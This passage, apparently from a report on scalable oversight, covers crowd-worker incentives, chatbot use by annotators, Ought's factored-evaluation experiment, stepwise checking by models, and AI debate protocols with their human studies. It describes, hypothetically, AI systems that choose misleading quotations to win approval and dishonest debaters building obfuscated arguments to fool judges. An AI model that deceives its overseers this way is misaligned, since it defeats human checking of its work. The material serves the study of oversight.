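| Both approve claims with an even number of words | 100% | 50% | 50 cents |

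The corrected rule removes the reward for laziness and also rewards workers for reporting flaws that most others miss. Suppose only 40% of careful workers would notice a particular flaw. Under the simple rule, a worker who notices it does better by approving the claim, since 60% of colleagues will approve it. Under the corrected rule, rejecting the claim earns an average of 22 cents (40 minus 18, because careful workers reject 18% of claims overall), while approving it loses an average of 22 cents. Reporting a flaw pays as long as more than 18% of colleagues would also report it. This is an advantage over a majority vote, which tends to miss subtle flaws.

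The main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that workers who agree to count words instead of reading earn more than four times as much as honest ones. Choosing pairs at random makes it harder for two friends to cheat, but it doesn't help if a trick spreads through the whole workforce. Wortman Vaughan cites research showing that crowd workers often know and talk to each other. An organiser could add some questions with known answers, which workers who count words would fail.

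Some evidence suggests that workers may answer more accurately when their pay gives them a reason to think about each other's answers. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw compared fourteen schemes on Mechanical Turk, including appeals to do the right thing, promises to review answers, and rewards for a team's performance. Workers with no special incentive gave an average of 2.08 correct answers. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) quotes the researchers as saying that two schemes clearly outperformed the rest, each adding almost half a correct answer. One penalised workers for disagreeing with others. The other was the "Bayesian truth serum", in which workers also predict what others will answer, and an answer earns more if it is more common than predicted.

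Appeals to conscience had no measurable effect on accuracy in the study. Its workers had no obvious way to coordinate, and it is weak evidence about how the same people would behave over thousands of units, under a rule they had time to exploit.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

Workers can now give matching answers without conspiring, because they can all ask the same chatbot. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using AI. The real number is probably higher, since 60% of researchers with more than five years' experience had noticed it, and they may be better at spotting it. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

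Velutharambath and colleagues also cite estimates of how many workers do this. A 2023 estimate was 30 to 40% for writing tasks. In a 2025 study, 34% of participants on Prolific, another platform for online studies, said they used AI for open-ended questions. These figures may not apply to yes-or-no verdicts, which take less effort. But if each of five judges had a 34% chance of asking the same chatbot, its answer would have a majority of the votes on 22% of units. On those units, the organiser would be paying five judges for a verdict it could have got more cheaply by asking the chatbot directly.

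This is especially bad for oversight, where people are hired to give a judgement that doesn't depend on a model. If the chatbot resembles the system under review, it may miss the same mistakes.

The researchers who noticed AI use mostly relied on writing style and unusually fast answers; 64% mentioned each. Small tasks make detection harder because a worker who returns only "supported" or "not supported" leaves no style to examine, and a fast answer may only mean that the claim was easy. Automatic detectors are unreliable, and AI answers can pass standard quality checks. Planted errors catch chatbot users only when the chatbot misses the errors.

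Most of these researchers had expected AI use. Of the 44, 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. About a third of the 31 had disabled copying and pasting, which slows cheating but doesn't prevent it. Of the ten who expected AI use but took no precautions, half weren't sure what to do.

Asking workers to quote the sentence that settles a claim would at least give the organiser something to check. A chatbot can find quotations too, but an invented one is easy to detect. The organiser could also allow AI help openly and record its output, although the experiment by Irons and colleagues suggests that people who see a model's explanation will accept more wrong answers.

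### Piecework and the book project

Pieceworkers also have little security when researchers suspect them of using AI. Of the 44 researchers who suspected it, 39% rejected submissions, 39% blocked workers, and 16% withheld payment. Since the signs of AI use are unreliable, some of those workers had probably done the job honestly. On Mechanical Turk, a worker whose submission is rejected earns nothing for the task, and their approval rating falls, which can shut them out of later jobs. Workers surveyed by Huang, Fleisig and Klein were frustrated by unexplained rejections.

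If a requester rejects answers that look odd, a worker's safest answer is the one everybody else will give. This is bad for anyone who wants to hear about unexpected errors.

Published figures on pay are mostly older than the current market for AI data work. A 2018 estimate cited by Huang, Fleisig and Klein put median earnings on Mechanical Turk at $1.77 an hour and the mean at $3.13. In their own survey, the median worker wanted at least $12 an hour before accepting a task. Hettiachchi and colleagues report that iMerit, a company with its own annotators, charged customers $6.12 an hour for each worker, so the workers presumably received less. The market now also includes lawyers and financial analysts who write rubrics, and these figures are a poor guide to their pay.

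Very high rates for single tasks can also backfire. One worker told Huang, Fleisig and Klein that people rush through well-paid tasks to finish as many as possible before others take them. Hourly pay removes that reason to hurry, although a company can bring it back by setting quotas. Mao, Kamar and colleagues found in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* that payment schemes with similar costs led to differences in accuracy and in time spent on each task.

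Requesters often know little about the people who do the work. For *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people who commissioned data work for AI systems. These requesters mostly used improvised screening tests to choose workers, and tended to mention workers only when blaming them for bad data. Rothschild and colleagues argue that this wastes knowledge, because the people who label data are often the first to notice problems with it. This is another reason to give the climate report's reviewers a place to record problems they weren't asked about.

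In OpenAI's book project, by contrast, Wu and colleagues paid labellers an hourly wage and gave them extensive training materials. Many of the labellers had already worked on an earlier OpenAI summarisation project, so they had time to build the shared habits that Ought hoped for from lasting teams. A second labeller often gave detailed feedback on a finished task, and the first could reply. Labellers who combined other people's summaries could comment on the quality of those summaries. Labellers also talked to the researchers regularly on Slack.

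Each of these measures addresses a problem that piecework doesn't solve. Workers paid by the hour don't lose money by stopping to think. Feedback shows them that somebody reads their work, which the discarded group in Chandler and Kapelner's experiment seems to have lacked. The right of reply matters because the second labeller can be wrong, and an argument between two careful people may reveal unclear instructions or a passage that needs more context.

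Wu and colleagues did not compare this arrangement with piecework, so nobody knows how much it improved the labels or which parts mattered. It also costs more per hour, and the project could afford it partly because a model did most of the units. Close contact is also risky because labellers' mistakes will no longer be independent if they discuss individual verdicts in a shared channel. An organiser can reduce this risk by letting people discuss the instructions but keeping verdicts private until everyone has answered.

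## How well can separate judges check an argument one step at a time?

Even careful workers can approve a false conclusion if each sees only a fragment of the argument. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), Ought tested how often this happens. In the method, which Ought called factored evaluation, researchers lay out an argument as a tree, give each step to judges who see only that step, and accept the conclusion only if every step passes.

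### How the experiment worked

Each trial began with a randomly chosen film review by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, with at least 90% confidence either way. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The experts were Ought employees, and they differed from the judges in having read the review.

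The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, by building a claim tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims supporting it, and quotations from the review supporting the subclaims. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step using only quotations from the review.

Every tree came in three versions. The first was the bare claim, the second had one level of evidence (quotations for and against the claim), and the third had two levels (subclaims, each with its own quotations). In the third version, some judges saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim and estimated how likely it was given its quotations. A judge saw at most about 600 characters of argument, while a full review could run to 5,000.

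At least four people judged each step. A step passed if a chosen percentile of their estimates was above a cut-off, and the weakest-link rule then determined the verdict on the whole claim.

Ought built 51 trees and analysed the 49 that had enough judgements, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgements, including 1,552 on the two-level trees, which had about four steps each and seven or eight judgements per step.

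### What the judges got right

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 correctly. The wording therefore didn't reveal the answers.

With two levels of evidence and the best cut-offs, the results were as follows.

| | Judges accepted | Judges rejected |
|---|---|---|
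| True claims (24) | 10 | 14 |
| False claims (25) | 1 | 24 |

Precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, is 10 out of 11, or 0.91. Recall, the share of true claims that the judges accepted, is 10 out of 24, or 0.42. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 34 out of 49, or 0.69. Calling every claim false would have given 25 correct verdicts out of 49, or 0.51, which is nine fewer than the judges got.

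Ought cared most about precision because it most wanted to avoid accepting false claims. But eleven acceptances are too few to measure precision well. The usual 95% interval runs from 59% to nearly 100%, and that doesn't account for how Ought chose the cut-offs.

### Why the result is fragile

Ought chose the percentile and the cut-off after seeing the judgements, looking for the highest recall that kept precision above 80%. Settings tuned to 49 trees will partly fit the quirks of those trees, so they would probably do worse on new ones. Ought acknowledges this and reports how other settings would have performed.

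| A step passes if | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 1st percentile is above 23% (best setting) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| the 1st percentile is above 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| the 25th percentile is above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| the median is above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With seven or eight judges, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest estimate, so the best setting lets any one judge fail a step by rating it very unlikely. The setting in the third row accepts half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An organiser choosing in advance might well have picked that setting because it looks like a sensible compromise.

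One result suggests that the judges could spot a bad step in roughly a third of the false arguments. Ought took the 25th percentile of the estimates for each step and looked at the weakest step in each tree. It was below 25% in nine of the 25 trees with false claims and in only one of the 24 with true claims. Rejecting just those ten trees would give an accuracy of 65%, close to the best setting. However, nearly all the errors would be the 16 false claims accepted, whereas the best setting mostly erred by rejecting true claims. The choice of cut-off therefore largely determines which kind of error remains.

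The judges also disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average estimate was above 50%, even when the claim was false. This helps explain why a veto did better than a median, which lets through any flaw that most judges miss.

Ought couldn't tell whether two levels of evidence were better than one. With one level and the best cut-offs for it, accuracy was 0.65 and precision 0.82. Judges of main claims in the two-level trees also had an advantage, because they saw up to 400 characters of subclaims, while judges with one level saw 200 characters of supporting quotations. This is disappointing for factored cognition, which depends on extra levels letting people judge things they otherwise couldn't.

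Ought hoped that much deeper trees would eventually allow judges to check claims about whole collections of books, but the judging would have to become much more reliable. In Ought's figures, 42% of sound arguments pass, with an average of 4.2 steps. If steps fail independently, each sound step passes about 81% of the time, and fewer than 2% of sound 20-step arguments would pass.

### How the arguments misled people

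To study the failures, Ought used the 25th percentile and a cut-off of 50%. On that basis, it counted nine false claims that the judges accepted and twelve true ones that they rejected.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and described "a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and the review says elsewhere that one is a college graduate. Ought describes cases like this as ones where a claim seems more than 60% likely to someone who has read only the quotation, but less than 10% likely to someone who has read the whole review. The context loss is therefore more than 50 percentage points.

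The second expert knew the claim was false but could quote only 200 characters to rebut it. In some of these cases, 300 characters would have been enough. In others, the evidence was scattered across the review and no short quotation could convey it.

A different problem arose with the claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. The reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap in the argument, and the second expert couldn't point it out because no sentence in the review says that the argument lacks evidence.

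Missing evidence was the most common problem. Missing evidence and overly complicated steps each contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances. Splitting the argument had made the steps short, but judges still had to weigh fine differences in wording.

True claims failed most often because the evidence for them was indirect. One film review describes what the main character, Ruth, puts up with: a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches black smoke, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her book. No single sentence shows much about whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is admiring. Someone arguing that the reviewer liked the film has to quote the paragraph in short pieces, which convey little of the praise.

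Not all of these failures were the judges' fault. Three of the nine false claims turned out not to be clearly false, and mistakes by the people who wrote the claims and built the trees contributed to eight of the twelve wrongful rejections. Better quality control might have raised the scores.

Other features of the experiment made the task easier than real oversight. The same expert wrote the claim and the tree and was told to choose claims that suited a two-level argument. Few claims required much inference from the text. Ought also notes that its experts may have been worse at defending false claims than true ones. An AI system that has learned to win approval would probably choose more misleading quotations. Some participants judged several steps from the same tree, although Ought left out judgements from people who said this had affected them.

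Ought suggested letting the second expert write rebuttals as claims with quotations of their own. This would have helped in the example of the film banned in China, where the flaw was easy to state but impossible to quote. Ought had not tried this when it published the results.

### Later studies with people

Later work also found that checkers disagree about single claims, even on subjects more factual than film reviews. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) mention that Elicit, a company that grew out of Ought, tried having non-expert contractors check claims about academic papers. The contractors agreed on only 38% of unsupported claims. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts checked claims in AI-written news reporting, and their agreement score was 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement.

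*VeriTrail* (2025) suggests that a checker's doubt is a useful warning of disagreement. Freelancers hired for the study checked 560 claims against a limited set of articles. Their agreement score was 0.68 on claims where none of them reported being unsure and 0.38 where at least one did. One of the researchers judged the same claims with all the articles available and found that only 13% needed the full set, so much of the disagreement probably had some cause other than missing context.

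*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge a claim better in steps. Of the 284 people recruited online, 233 met the quality criteria and were included in the analysis. Each person got ten claims that could each be split into three facts. One claim was that the historian Edgar McInnis wrote poetry in his spare time, won the Newdigate Prize in 1925 and received a master's degree from Oxford in 1930. One group judged each claim as a whole. Another judged the three facts separately before deciding on the claim. Everyone then saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong for three of the ten claims, and could change their answer.

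People who judged each claim as a whole were right 71% of the time, compared with 66% for those who worked in steps. Another group, who worked in steps and also rated how useful each document was, scored 62% and found the work more mentally demanding.

He and colleagues conclude that working in steps can help when the AI system's advice is wrong, but their figures for the three claims with wrong advice only weakly support this. Working in steps raised accuracy from 9% to 26% on one claim and from 59% to 63% on another, but lowered it from 33% to 15% on the third. Average accuracy on the three claims was 34% with or without steps. On the seven claims with correct advice, working in steps lowered average accuracy from 86% to 80%.

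The largest drop was on a true claim about Adrian Haynes, a Wampanoag chief who served in the US Navy. The documents neither confirmed nor refuted one of its three facts. Of the people who judged the claim whole, 80% got it right, compared with 50% of those who worked in steps. One unverifiable step seems to have made many people doubt a claim they would otherwise have accepted, which is the same effect the weakest-link rule has.

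Each person in this study saw all three facts, so the study doesn't test separate judges. But it does show that splitting a claim can lower accuracy even when each person sees all the parts.

### Models that check one step at a time

Most recent tests of stepwise checking use models as judges. This makes it easy to compare judging a whole argument with judging each step, though a model may make different mistakes than a person would.

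George and Stuhlmüller had a model split a summary into claims, estimate the probability that the source supported each one, and multiply these probabilities to get a score for the summary. Unlike Ought in 2020, they set the cut-off for this score on a separate set of examples. On 4,000 summaries, half of which contained a subtle fabrication, ChatGPT was right 71.2% of the time when it checked each claim in a separate prompt and 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in one prompt. GPT-4 gained almost nothing, scoring 76.2% with separate checks and 75.5% when it reasoned about the whole summary.

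*MiniCheck* (2024) reports a similar result for GPT-4. Splitting each claim into two to four facts, all of which had to pass, barely changed its performance and cost two to four times as much. In both tests the checker had the source document, whereas Ought's judges had only the quotations someone had chosen for them.

Mathematics should suit stepwise checking better, because each step follows from a few earlier ones. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues had a model identify the earlier steps that each new step relied on, then had a model judge whether the new step followed from those alone. This made error detection 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate, mainly because models given the full solution tended to approve whatever step came next.

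In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had a model check a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and reject the proof if any check found an error. The table shows how both methods performed on sound and flawed material.

| Model and material | Sound material accepted, whole | Sound material accepted, in parts | Flaws caught, whole | Flaws caught, in parts |
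|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, steps in school-level solutions | 97% | 89% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, steps in school-level solutions | 96% | 94% | 48% | 55% |
| GPT-5-mini, olympiad proofs | 92% | 85% | 66% | 82% |

Checking in parts catches more flaws in every row, but it also rejects more sound work. Under the weakest-link rule, wrongly rejecting one step rejects the whole argument, so small error rates on single steps add up. On a harder set of problems, Mukherjee and colleagues found that GPT-4o accepted 98.6% of the steps in correct solutions when given everything before them, and 91.8% when given only what each step relied on. If errors are independent, a correct ten-step solution would pass 87% of the time with the full context and 43% without it.

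Some of these apparent losses may be mistakes in the answer key. Huang, Tang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that human graders had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a serious error that the graders had missed in nine proofs and a minor error in another nine, and its other two objections were nonsense. Of a much smaller model's objections, 18 of 20 were nonsense. A veto is therefore more useful when the judges rarely invent problems. The researchers also found that majority voting made almost no difference, which fits the pattern in Ought's data.

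Stepwise checking doesn't always help, even in mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had a model split proofs into steps, judge each step independently and combine the verdicts. They found no improvement. One possible reason for the different results is that the veto method always includes a check of the whole proof, while this one relied on the steps alone.

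Models also struggle with conflicting evidence, such as the quotations for and against a claim that Ought's judges saw. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), four model judges often picked a side when they should have answered that the evidence conflicted. Examining the evidence piece by piece before answering corrected 42% to 55% of these errors. Part of the improvement came from the judges answering "conflicting" more often in general, including when the evidence was one-sided.

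### True statements that add up to a false story

Judges who see one step at a time can't notice a deception that depends entirely on how the steps fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. They kept the events in each summary but changed their order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing with John first, so Amy seems to have provoked the violence.

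GPT-4o mini, a small model, scored how well each text matched its source. When it checked facts separately, it ranked an accurate summary above an altered one 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. When it read the whole summary, it did so 64.2% of the time. That is still poor, and current models would probably do much better with the whole text. But separate checks would still fail with a better model, because every fact they examine is true.

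Zheng and colleagues improved on existing fact-by-fact methods by more than 8% by also checking the order of events. This worked because they knew which relationship between the facts to check. For the film banned in China, someone would have had to ask specifically whether the reviewer was excited because of the politics.

### When small checks can be trusted

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person should prefer a series of small checks to one large one. Small checks are easier to carry out correctly, but each adds another chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim, and a fixed amount of effort has to be divided among them. They are worthwhile only if they are easier by enough to outweigh these disadvantages. Every check must also have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the AI system argues.

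Some kinds of work meet this last condition. To check whether a computer has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly, a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. If the answer is wrong anywhere, each check exposes it at least half the time, so five checks miss it at most about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues show that five of these checks can meet an error target that one full multiplication, with the same effort, would miss. They assumed rather than measured how difficult each task would be for a person.

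Checks on a written report are usually weaker, because an error on one page doesn't show up on the others. If 10 of the 200 figures in the climate report are wrong, checking one at random has a 5% chance of finding an error, and it takes about 59 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Ought's claim trees did not guarantee judges any minimum chance of finding a flaw, because the person arguing for the claim chose which quotations they saw. A judge could evaluate the "rich kids" quotation perfectly and still have no chance of learning that one of the activists had finished college. Judges who could open the review at a random place would have some chance of finding this out, though they might have to read much of it before reaching the relevant sentence.

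## How does dividing the work compare with debate?

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge, and each can point out what the other has left out. In Ought's experiment, a debater who had read the whole review could have told the judges that one of the "rich kids" had finished college, which they had no way of knowing. Ought's second expert had a similar but smaller role, and could not choose which steps the judges looked at.

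Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the basic procedure:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system said the most useful true thing.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss, and developers train both to win.

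After training, developers can skip the debate and use the answer from step 2.

Suppose two models debate where a judge should go on holiday, each proposing a destination and criticising the other's. The first suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the fast service takes only two weeks. The judge never reads a full comparison of beaches, prices and weather. Beth Barnes, who has run debate experiments, used a similar example on the podcast AXRP (2021) to contrast debate with giving sub-tasks to copies of a model.

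Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, training systems to win debates should also train them to be honest.

### Why one path can be enough

Suppose a system called Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below one million, which is one too many. She has to count the primes in each half of the range. If her two counts add up to 78,499, at least one is wrong, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice had given the true total and true counts at every stage, Bob would have had no false count to point to.

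The same reasoning applies whenever a claim follows from its sub-claims. If the claim is false, at least one sub-claim must be false, so the opponent contests a false one. The defender supports it with smaller sub-claims, the opponent again contests a false one, and eventually they reach a claim the judge can check.

Suppose the climate report's main recommendation rests on five sub-claims, each of those rests on five more, and so on for six levels. The tree has 5⁶, or 15,625, end points. Checking everything means judging all of them, plus the 3,906 steps above them, where someone must decide whether five sub-claims support a claim. In a debate, the opponent picks one sub-claim at each level, so the judge follows six steps down and checks one end point. A seventh level would multiply the end points by five but add only one step to the debate.

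One path might start with the claim that a food-waste programme is the best policy. The opponent contests the programme's cost, then the cost of collection, the cost per lorry trip, the price of fuel, the source for that price, and finally whether the source's figure includes tax. A non-expert could check that last point by opening the source.

The saving depends on the opponent choosing well. If only one end point is false, a random path has a 1 in 15,625 chance of reaching it.

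Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little a judge could read in principle. One system writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other names a step it says is wrong. The judge reads which step that is, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a computation with s simple steps, this takes at most

log₂(s) + 3

bits (single yes-or-no symbols), or about 23 for a million steps. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. It also counts only what the judge reads, since the first system still has to write out all million steps.

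Irving and colleagues tested debate with pictures of handwritten digits. A judging program that saw six random pixels of each picture named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of pictures. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name its false digit in advance, so this requirement accounted for much of the benefit.

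### Comparing the three arrangements

Dividing the work, checking an argument step by step, and holding a debate all let people judge material they haven't read in full. They differ in who decides what people look at.

| | Workers who each do part of the job | Separate judges who each check one sub-claim | One judge of a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the cutting | The organiser, a fixed rule, a model or the workers | Whoever builds the argument | The defender lists sub-claims and the opponent picks one |
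| What the judge sees | One unit and any context sent with it | One claim and the support offered for it | The whole exchange along one path |
| Units checked in the example | 15,625 end points, plus 3,906 steps to combine them | 19,531 | Six steps down to one end point |
| Who supplies missing context | The organiser | Whoever builds the argument, sometimes with a critic | The opponent |
| What rewards honesty | Pay and checks on workers | A false step can sink the argument | Each side wins by exposing the other's lies |
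| How it fails | Lost context, careless work, errors in combining | True steps that mislead together, sound arguments rejected | The opponent misses the flaw, or the judge falls for rhetoric |

The biggest practical difference is context. When an organiser divides a job, somebody has to guess in advance what each worker will need to know. A debater has read everything and is competing to win, so it has an incentive to mention the one fact that changes the meaning of a quotation. It can also point out an omission, such as a cheaper policy that the climate report never considers.

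Debate is less suited to detecting a slight bias on every page, because each exchange follows one path. One debater could still claim that the report favours carbon capture on 150 of its 200 pages, and the other could challenge the count for particular pages. Irving and colleagues say this kind of summary works when the evidence combines by something as simple as addition, but they are unsure about other cases. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate doesn't solve the problem of combining evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason.

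A debate also covers only the question it started with. If the defender of the food-waste programme wins, the official learns little about the chapter on power grids. Two hundred workers checking a page each would take far longer in total, but they would return a list of errors from the whole report.

In theory, a perfect debate and a perfect tree of subquestions, as in iterated amplification, are equally powerful. With a judge who can do only quick computations, either can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an enormous amount of time. In practice, whoever builds a tree has to think of the right subquestions, while in a debate the AI systems search for them.

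### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a serious problem with debate, which they called obfuscated arguments. When they asked people to debate physics questions, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from cryptography, a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, but no known method can factor a large enough number on an ordinary computer in a feasible time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors up to its square root into 15,625 ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that one does but can only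 guess which, and for almost every range the opponent might pick, the dishonest debater's claim is true.

A debater can build an obfuscated argument for a false claim F without special mathematics. The debater picks some statement A that nobody can confidently call true or false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but neither looks less plausible than the other. The debater can then defend each in the same way. After ten rounds, the argument rests on 1,024 statements, only one of which is false, so any one of them is 99.9% likely to be true.

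The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument that the opponent says must contain a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments small enough to check thoroughly or robust enough to survive a few errors.

Using separate judges doesn't reliably solve this problem, even though they don't need an opponent to guide them. If people can judge every end point correctly, checking all 1,024 will find the flaw, but that takes the work debate is meant to avoid. Checking only a sample will probably miss it. Often the end points are also too hard for anyone to judge with certainty, like a range with trillions of possible factors. Each judge can then reasonably say that a step is 99.9% likely to be true, and every step passes. Multiplying the 1,024 probabilities gives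 about 37% for the whole argument, but it gives the same figure for a sound argument whose steps looked equally likely.

Workers who each do part of a job have the same difficulty if someone divides it into questions they can't answer.

### Writing everything out, or estimating

One solution is to require a complete argument from the start. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computation, even if its opponent uses vastly more. The drawback, according to the 2025 paper, is that debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people could check. For a large program, they would have to document every piece so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the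 version people can check may be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

Prover-estimator debate tries to avoid writing everything out. It works like this:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely a "yes" is. The prover earns a starting reward, which is higher on average if the estimator finds its answer likely.
2. The prover splits the claim into sub-claims.
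3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The prover picks one sub-claim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process on that sub-claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

At each level, the prover gains if it correctly says whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low, and it gains more for bigger errors. The estimator's new probabilities are checked against its earlier ones, and at the end against the person's judgement.

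The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose one of five sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can assign an 80% chance that each is true and a 0% chance that all five are. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's figure is only 20 percentage points off. If the prover hides the flaw again at the next level, the error shrinks to 4 points, and after six levels it is 1 in 15,625, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding flaws.

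Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can withstand a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover has. The computing power it needs grows quickly with the number of sub-claims at each level, in proportion to 2³ᵠ for q sub-claims, so the prover can use only a few at a time.

An honest prover can win only if it can answer every sub-claim correctly and its argument is stable. Stable means that if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose a drug worked in 200 of 300 studies, and the claim is that it worked in most of them. Overturning the claim would take errors in a quarter of the 200, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all 300 studies being right, ρ is 300.

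This protocol therefore does worst on long arguments in which every step must hold, and it will reject some that are sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they would rather lose a useful answer than approve a false one. They corrected their definition of stability in a July 2026 revision after finding an error in the main theorem. The corrected theorem still assumes that the person's final judgement is right, and it doesn't show how many real questions have stable arguments.

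### When people judge debates

The first result with a large group of non-experts was discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 Mechanical Turk workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Depending on the question, they had only the story, the story with short extracts chosen to support each answer, or the story with both the extracts and a written argument for each side. Workers did best with the extracts but no arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments, and workers who reported reading them did no better than those who reported ignoring them.

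These arguments were hardly a debate, because the two writers worked separately and never replied to each other. If one quoted a character misleadingly, nobody pointed it out.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection but let people argue back and forth. The judges could not open the story. They saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the website marked as genuine, but they could ask questions and decide when to stop. The study compared debate with a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

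Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 sessions with one adviser (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, and the judges saw only 3.5% of each story on average. Dishonest advisers fooled judges 40% of the time, often because the judge never got them to reveal the crucial evidence. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate's advantage disappeared, and judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% with one adviser. GPT-4 gave less useful evidence, repeated itself, and was bad at defending false answers.

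Another test a few months later had better results with AI debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the debate used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after three rounds of debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. In tests with models as judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. These results support the assumption that truth has an advantage when both sides can speak, at least for questions about a short text.

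The results are less encouraging outside story questions. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 192 people questions on law, surgery and the artificial language Lojban. Everyone could question GPT-3.5, and half also saw the model's arguments for both answers. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by accepting its answers.

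| Study | Judges | What the two sides did | Correct with debate | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Crowd workers with 90 seconds | One argument each, no replies | No clear gain | Best with extracts alone |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Students and researchers | Several rounds | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Students and researchers | Several rounds | 78% | 80% with one adviser |
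| Khan and colleagues | Trained and screened workers | Three rounds | 88% | 78% with one adviser, 60% with no help |
| Recchia and colleagues | Online participants | One argument each, no replies | 73% | 69% without the arguments, 75% for the model alone |

In the two tests where debate helped, the sides replied to each other, argued well, and could prove their points with genuine quotations. A quotation can often settle what happened in a story, but it settles much less in surgery, where a non-expert may not understand what it implies.

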